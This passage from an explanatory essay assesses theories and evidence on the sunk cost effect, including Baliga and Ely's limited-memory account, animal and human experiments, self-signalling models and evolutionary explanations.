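They made the argument precise with a simulation. An agent's willingness to wait averages 18 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5. The agent accepts an offer if its willingness exceeds the delay. Its willingness then drifts at random, and the agent quits if it falls below the time remaining. From these figures, we can calculate that an agent that accepts a 15-second delay is willing to wait about 20 seconds on average, while one that accepts a 25-second delay is willing to wait about 27. The second agent is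 therefore less likely to quit with ten seconds left, although neither agent considers the time already spent.

*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) is a reply from the group that developed the waiting tasks. When they changed the simulation so that the agent accepted every offer, the apparent sunk cost effect was at least as strong. From this and other simulations, they conclude that selection does not cause the effect in the model. In their view, the effect arises because the model makes quitting harder as time passes.

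This part of the reply is not convincing. Accepting every offer removes selection at the start, but the agent can still quit during the wait, so the trials that last longest are those in which its willingness stayed high. The threshold for quitting falls over time, but it depends only on how long is left, so with ten seconds to go it is the same whether the agent has waited five seconds or fifteen.

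Redish and colleagues' comparison with real animals is a better argument. When they set Ott and colleagues' model to match how variably each animal accepted offers, it could reproduce the observed sunk cost effect only by misestimating the animals' general tendency to quit. Ott and colleagues showed that selection can produce the pattern, but their simple model doesn't explain all the behaviour of the mice and rats.

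The same problem affects recent evidence on mental effort. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online whether they would solve arithmetic problems to advance imaginary projects. Participants were more willing to solve a problem if they had already solved one for the same project. They were also more willing to solve a hard problem if the previous one had been hard rather than easy.

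Bogdanov and colleagues found this in both experiments, which makes a chance result less likely. But participants reached the second problem only in projects they had chosen to start, whereas the comparison includes new projects they could still turn down. Someone who feels energetic enough to accept one hard problem may simply be more willing to do another. The statistical analysis accounts for lasting differences in people's willingness to work, but not for changes in a person's motivation from one project to the next.

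### Costs that change after the decision

Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by studying costs that change by chance after someone has committed to a project. Such changes are also a hard test for the memory theory, because they are unrelated to the reasons for starting. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* puts the theatre study in this category, because the buyers learned of the discount only after saying they wanted a season ticket. If they had all been ready to pay the full price, the price they paid was not evidence of how much they wanted to see the plays. Buyers who had forgotten their reasons should therefore have ignored the price, but those who paid more still went more often.

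Baliga and Ely could answer that the buyers remembered the price but forgot that the discount was a surprise. Those who paid more would then wrongly infer that they had been keener to go. This is plausible for people buying theatre tickets, but less so for a company that kept detailed records of an acquisition.

Guenzel studied acquisitions of this kind by publicly held firms. According to *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, firms were less willing to sell a business if its cost had risen by chance after they decided to buy it. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions*, Guenzel notes that standard economics would predict no such relationship. The memory theory would not predict one either.

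The effect was also much weaker once the chief executive who had led the acquisition stepped down. Under the memory theory, we would expect it to be stronger, since a successor usually knows less about the original reasons and should rely more on the price. Guenzel's result fits better with the idea that people stick with a decision to justify having made it.

A laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen offers similar evidence, since sunk costs had a larger effect on participants who were responsible for the first investment. But this result is also compatible with the memory theory, because people can't infer their own forgotten reasons from a cost that somebody else imposed.

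None of these later studies repeated Baliga and Ely's comparison of people who remembered a project's value with people who had forgotten it. A 2019 experiment by Hong, Huang and Zhao is closer to the theory in "Mnemonomics" because it treats past costs as signals to a person's later self.

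## Which agents with limited memory does the result apply to?

Baliga and Ely's argument applies only to an agent that has forgotten why it started a project but still knows what it paid. The agent must have known the price beforehand and taken it into account when deciding to start. It must also have made that decision sensibly, and have no better record of what it knew at the time.

### What goes wrong without each condition

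The initiation cost helps only an agent that has forgotten *X* but still remembers the cost. A very rough memory of the cost may not be good enough to change a decision, although Baliga and Ely consider even that useful. In the three-agent example, suppose the agent later recalls whether it paid 1 or 6 and is right with probability *q* > 1/2. If it finishes at *c*2 = 10 only when it recalls paying 6, it earns (5.5 + 1.5*q*) / 4 on average. Always finishing requires no memory and earns 1.625. So the agent gains from its memory of the cost only if that memory is right more than two-thirds of the time.

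Now suppose the agent remembers the cost but learned it only after committing itself. When deciding whether to start, it expects to pay 3.5 on average. It declines projects worth 7, because they bring at most 3 before the initiation cost is subtracted, and starts those worth 12. Later it can infer from having started that *X* is 12. The size of the cost adds no information about *X*, so the agent should finish whether it paid 1 or 6.

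An unforeseen cost can be evidence about how much a project will still cost, rather than about the forgotten reasons. Baliga and Ely mention a 2010 model by McAfee, Mialon and Mialon in which a large investment that has failed to complete a project suggests that little remains to be spent. This inference holds if the chance that the next dollar completes the project rises with the amount already spent. The model requires no forgetting, so it applies to many agents that Baliga and Ely's argument doesn't cover.

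The earlier self need not have chosen perfectly. An agent that paid 6 is justified in finishing at *c*2 = 10 if there is at least a 60% chance that *X* is 12. If its earlier self accepted every project worth 12 at a cost of 6 and mistakenly accepted half of those worth 7, the chance is 1 / 1.5, or 67%, and the agent should finish. If the earlier self accepted every project, the chance is only 50% and the agent should stop.

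An over-optimistic earlier self can also produce the Concorde effect, as the naive investor does. But if the later self doesn't allow for the optimism, it will finish too many projects.

### Organisations whose managers change

Baliga and Ely suggest that the forgetful agent could also be a long-lived organisation run by a succession of executives, each of whom inherits projects without all the information used to plan them. Piccione and Rubinstein attribute a similar interpretation of imperfect recall to the game theorist John Isbell, who in 1957 described an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times.

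Organisations do forget. Baliga and Ely cite studies in which aircraft makers, shipbuilders and pizza franchises lost some of their production experience. They also quote the case of an aerospace company that chose an engineer to become its expert in a new technology. The managers who had championed the technology moved away, and the engineer returned to normal duties. When the technology later proved critical, the company repeated the process because nobody remembered that it already had an expert. But this company forgot the investment as well as the reasons for it, so its later managers could not have inferred anything from the cost.

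Baliga and Ely's main business example is IBM. Lou Gerstner replaced John Akers as chief executive in 1993 and at first continued Akers's two-year-old restructuring. In Baliga and Ely's interpretation, the information behind the restructuring had been lost by then, but the plan still reflected it, which gave Gerstner a reason to continue.

The example fits the theory only loosely. If Gerstner inferred anything, he inferred it from the existence of a plan rather than from how much IBM had spent on it. He also said he wanted to see the current system implemented before trying alternatives, a reason he could have given even if he had known everything Akers knew.

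In organisations, the earlier manager may also have had different aims from the successor. A manager who wanted a larger department might pay a high price for a project of little value to the firm, and a successor who took the price as a sign of quality would be misled. Politics can also keep a project going when nobody has forgotten anything. According to a description quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, the British government privately regarded Concorde as a commercial disaster but could not withdraw for political and legal reasons. If so, Baliga and Ely's explanation does not apply to Concorde, even though the Concorde effect is named after it.

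The same essay does support their argument on one point. It warns that managers who cancel projects to avoid sunk-cost thinking may make mistakes if they don't know why their predecessors started those projects.

### Why not leave a note?

An investor who expects to forget *X* could write it down. In Baliga and Ely's model a single number would be enough, or just a tick in the three-agent example. The agent could tick each project that is worth 12 and costs 1 to start, so that its later self knows to finish it. This would recover everything the agent still loses by forgetting *X*. Each tick raises the project's average return by 1 point, so a tick is worthwhile if making it costs less than that.

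Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such devices by assumption, which lets them ignore the trade-off between better memory and the resources it requires. Baliga and Ely don't discuss notes at length, but their examples suggest why people may not have any. A property developer accumulates invoices even if he doesn't mean to keep a record, but he has to make an effort to write down his reasons.

The objection is strongest against the investor in Baliga and Ely's main model, who foresees exactly what they will forget and so has every reason to write a note. It is weaker against the naive investor, who expects to remember *X* and so sees no need for a note, but still shows the Concorde effect. The result is therefore most plausible for people who did not expect to forget, or whose records somebody else failed to keep.

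### Spending money to convince a later self

A note helps only if the later self believes it. Hong and Zhao (2015), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device*, examine when the later self would believe it. In their model, a person starts a project and then learns *θ*, its probability of success. Success pays *V*. The person can take a costly action that does nothing for the project but is easier to bear when *θ* is high. Their examples include gangsters' painful tattoos and a couple's love letters and photographs. Later, the person remembers the action but not *θ*, learns the cost *k* of continuing, and decides whether to continue.

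The two selves may disagree because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. Hong and Zhao represent it by multiplying all future payoffs by a number *β* below 1. To the earlier self, both *k* and *V* lie in the future, so it wants the project to continue if *k* is at most *θV*. The later self incurs *k* immediately and continues only if *k* is at most *βθV*.

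For example, let *V* be 100, *β* be 0.6, and *θ* be 0.5 for a weak project and 0.8 for a strong one. Let *k* be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. The earlier self wants a weak project to continue up to a cost of 50, but a later self that knows the project is weak stops at 30. If the later self thought the project was strong, it would continue up to 48, closer to the earlier self's limit of 50. The earlier self would gain about 1.2 on average from this mistake, so it has a motive to exaggerate. A note that calls the project strong therefore gives the later self no information, because the earlier self would write it whether the project was weak or strong.

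The owner of a strong project can prove its strength by taking an action that would cost the owner of a weak project slightly more than 1.2. The action costs the strong project's owner less than that, and being believed is worth about 4.4. The later self continues 48% of the time after seeing the action and 30% otherwise. Hong and Zhao prove that when there are many levels of *θ*, a higher past cost makes continuing more likely throughout.

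Without present bias, the earlier self would not want to exaggerate a project's strength. If it made a weak project look strong, the later self would continue at any cost up to 80, and the earlier self would lose 4.5 on average. The earlier self can therefore "talk" to the later self, as Hong and Zhao put it, and has no reason to spend money on a signal. They add that if there is a smallest amount a person can spend, patient selves could use it as a code. The code would work even if spending meant that the project was weak, so the spending is only a label, like the tick, and proves nothing by itself.

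In Baliga and Ely's model, the investor pays the initiation cost *c*1 because the project cannot start otherwise, and would prefer to pay less. The cost is informative even though the investor does not pay it to send a message. Because the investor's earlier and later selves want the same thing, the later self would also believe a note from the earlier one.

Hong and Zhao argue that Baliga and Ely's result has another limit. People often learn the most important facts about a project after starting it, as PhD students do about academic life, and the initiation cost is not evidence of those facts. The criticism is fair if there is only a single initial payment. But a student who decides each year whether to enrol again also makes later payments, and these are evidence of what he knew when he made them.

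In a later version, *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (2019), Hong, Huang and Zhao add that past costs help the two selves coordinate when present bias is mild. The results of their laboratory experiment were consistent with their theory. But their theory and Baliga and Ely's both predict that people who have paid more will continue more often, so that pattern alone would not show whether people were disciplining their later selves or recovering forgotten reasons.

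### The absent-minded driver

Imperfect recall can make a well-chosen plan look wrong while the agent is carrying it out. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver who must take the second of two exits to get home. The exits look the same, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. His payoff is 0 if he takes the first exit, 4 if he takes the second, and 1 if he drives past both.

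If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his average payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Now suppose he arrives at an exit and thinks again. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he believes with probability 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6 that he is at the first. If he switched to continuing with probability *q*, he would expect

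0.6 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*q*).

This expected payoff is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. Yet a driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would earn only 1 on average. The reasoning fails because the change applies at both exits, and his belief about which exit he is at depends on the probability he is changing.

Baliga and Ely's investor avoids this conflict because it decides only once whether to finish a project. That decision cannot change which projects it started, so its belief about *X* stays the same whatever it chooses.

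Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver faces no paradox, because the considerations differ between planning and acting but are not inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves offer a way to avoid the paradox, though it requires an assumption that the investor's plan does not need. If the driver assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit whatever he does now, then leaving and continuing both give an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

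### Other models of forgetting

In a 2002 model by David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, people remember their past actions but not the information that led to them. They face the same decision repeatedly and tend to repeat what they did before. Baliga and Ely note that this inertia is not a sunk cost effect, which requires the decision to change. For example, an investor first decides whether to start a project and later decides whether to finish it at a new cost.

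Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2004 model concerns personal rules, such as diets and monthly savings targets. People forget their motives but remember whether they kept to the rule. If they resist temptation today, they can later take that as evidence of their willpower, which helps them persist, though they may become too rigid. As in Hong and Zhao's model, a person's earlier and later selves disagree. People therefore have a reason to impress their later selves, unlike Baliga and Ely's investor.

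In Andrea Wilson's 2003 model, an agent with bounded memory receives a series of noisy signals and cannot retain them all. The agent has no past purchase to learn from. Wilson shows that it will favour evidence that confirms its existing view and will be over- or underconfident in its ability to interpret ambiguous information.

### Using a cost as evidence and honouring it

Philosophers say people honour sunk costs when the past payment itself moves them to carry on. Doody describes this as choosing one option when, with all else the same, you would have chosen the other had you not paid. He acknowledges that it isn't obvious what "all else" should include, and how we classify Baliga and Ely's investor depends on this. If we hold the investor's estimate of *X* fixed, removing the past cost doesn't change the choice, so the investor isn't honouring sunk costs. If we let the estimate change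 too, the investor seems to be honouring them. The first reading fits their argument better, because an investor who paid 6 and infers that *X* is 12 would act the same way after reading a reliable note that *X* is 12. Someone who honours sunk costs would still care about the 6 after reading the note.

Robert Nozick defended a tendency to honour sunk costs in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) because we can use it to overcome other irrational tendencies. Hong and Zhao quote his remark that we might be ill advised to take a pill that cured us of it. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who expects to feel too lazy to go to a concert on Saturday, so they buy a ticket on Friday, knowing that having paid will get them out of the house. This person hasn't forgotten anything, but they face a temptation that Baliga and Ely's investor does not.

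There is some evidence for Nozick's view. *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which sunk costs left participants better off by making them work harder. But the benefit depends on the temptation. Hong and Zhao point out that someone who has paid for an all-you-can-eat buffet may overeat to get their money's worth. In *Sunk Cost Effect, Self-Control, and Contract Design*, Zhang, Iyer and colleagues (2024) model services such as health clubs and find that the sunk cost effect helps customers commit but leaves them less flexible.

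Thomas Kelly gives a different defence in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). He argues that although we cannot change what happened, we can affect whether it was worthwhile. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of someone who wants other people's sacrifices not to have been in vain. That person could reasonably continue a project for this reason even if they remembered everything about it. Kelly's argument doesn't really conflict with the textbook rule, because finishing the project would still redeem the sacrifices, and that could count as part of *X*.

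Doody's own defence rests on what he calls diachronic misfortune, which is ending up worse off than you would have been had you made different choices along the way. Carrying on with a project can help to hide a misfortune that abandoning it can reveal. He thinks it is reasonable for social creatures to want to hide it, because they depend on others seeing them as good partners. This also explains why homeowners feel no urge to burn down their houses to get some use from their fire insurance, since doing so would not make a flattering story.

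People who honour sunk costs for Doody's reason keep paying for a project to protect their reputation by looking consistent. Their later payments no longer show that they thought the project valuable. Someone who forgot why they had paid could then mistake the payments for a sign of value.

### A habit that outlasts its usefulness

In Baliga and Ely's broadest interpretation, the sunk cost bias is an inherited rule of thumb that compensates for poor memory. Because such a rule would suit average conditions, Baliga and Ely expect people to follow it even when their memory is good, and sometimes when the rule biases their decisions in the wrong direction.

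The three-agent example shows how much this account requires. Suppose evolution could give the agent only one of two habits. If it always goes by the initiation cost, it earns 1.75 per project whether or not it remembers *X*. If it never does so, it earns 2.00 when it remembers *X* and 1.625 when it forgets. Going by the cost is therefore the better habit only if the agent forgets *X* more than two-thirds of the time. An agent that sometimes remembers *X* and sometimes forgets it would do better than with either habit if it could switch between them according to its memory, so the account also has to explain why people can't switch. Yet Baliga and Ely explain their experiment by saying that the students did switch, from a pro-rata habit to a Concorde one.

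Ely's *Kludged* suggests that if evolution mostly makes small changes, it can keep adding patches around a flaw, leaving behaviour indefinitely worse than it could be. People could therefore have kept a sunk cost habit instead of evolving better memories, but this isn't evidence that the habit arose to compensate for limited memory.

Baliga and Ely acknowledge that this kind of explanation has critics and cite a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The paper compares some biological traits to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left when builders set a dome on arches. Artists may decorate these spaces, but builders didn't create them for decoration. Similarly, a trait may be a by-product of something else, so a plausible story about its usefulness doesn't show that it evolved to be useful.

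Researchers have told several such stories about the sunk cost bias. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes Felix Hoeffler's 2008 proposal that persistence helps people learn what their choices are worth, since they learn little from projects they abandon. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that the bias is a by-product of applying the rule "don't waste" too widely. They claimed that animals show no clear signs of it and that young children show less of it than adults. In one study they cite, mice raising four pups defended them as fiercely as mice that had been raising eight and had four left. But the later waiting experiments with rodents cast doubt on the first claim, and in several later studies children honoured sunk costs at least as often as adults.

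Evidence on age also fits the memory theory poorly. If people use past costs to make up for their own forgetting, older adults should do so more, because memory tends to decline with age. The essay cites studies by JoNell Strough and colleagues in which people over sixty resisted sunk costs better than students did. The kludge account is consistent with this result, because an inherited habit need not depend on a person's own memory, but it would have been equally consistent with the opposite result.
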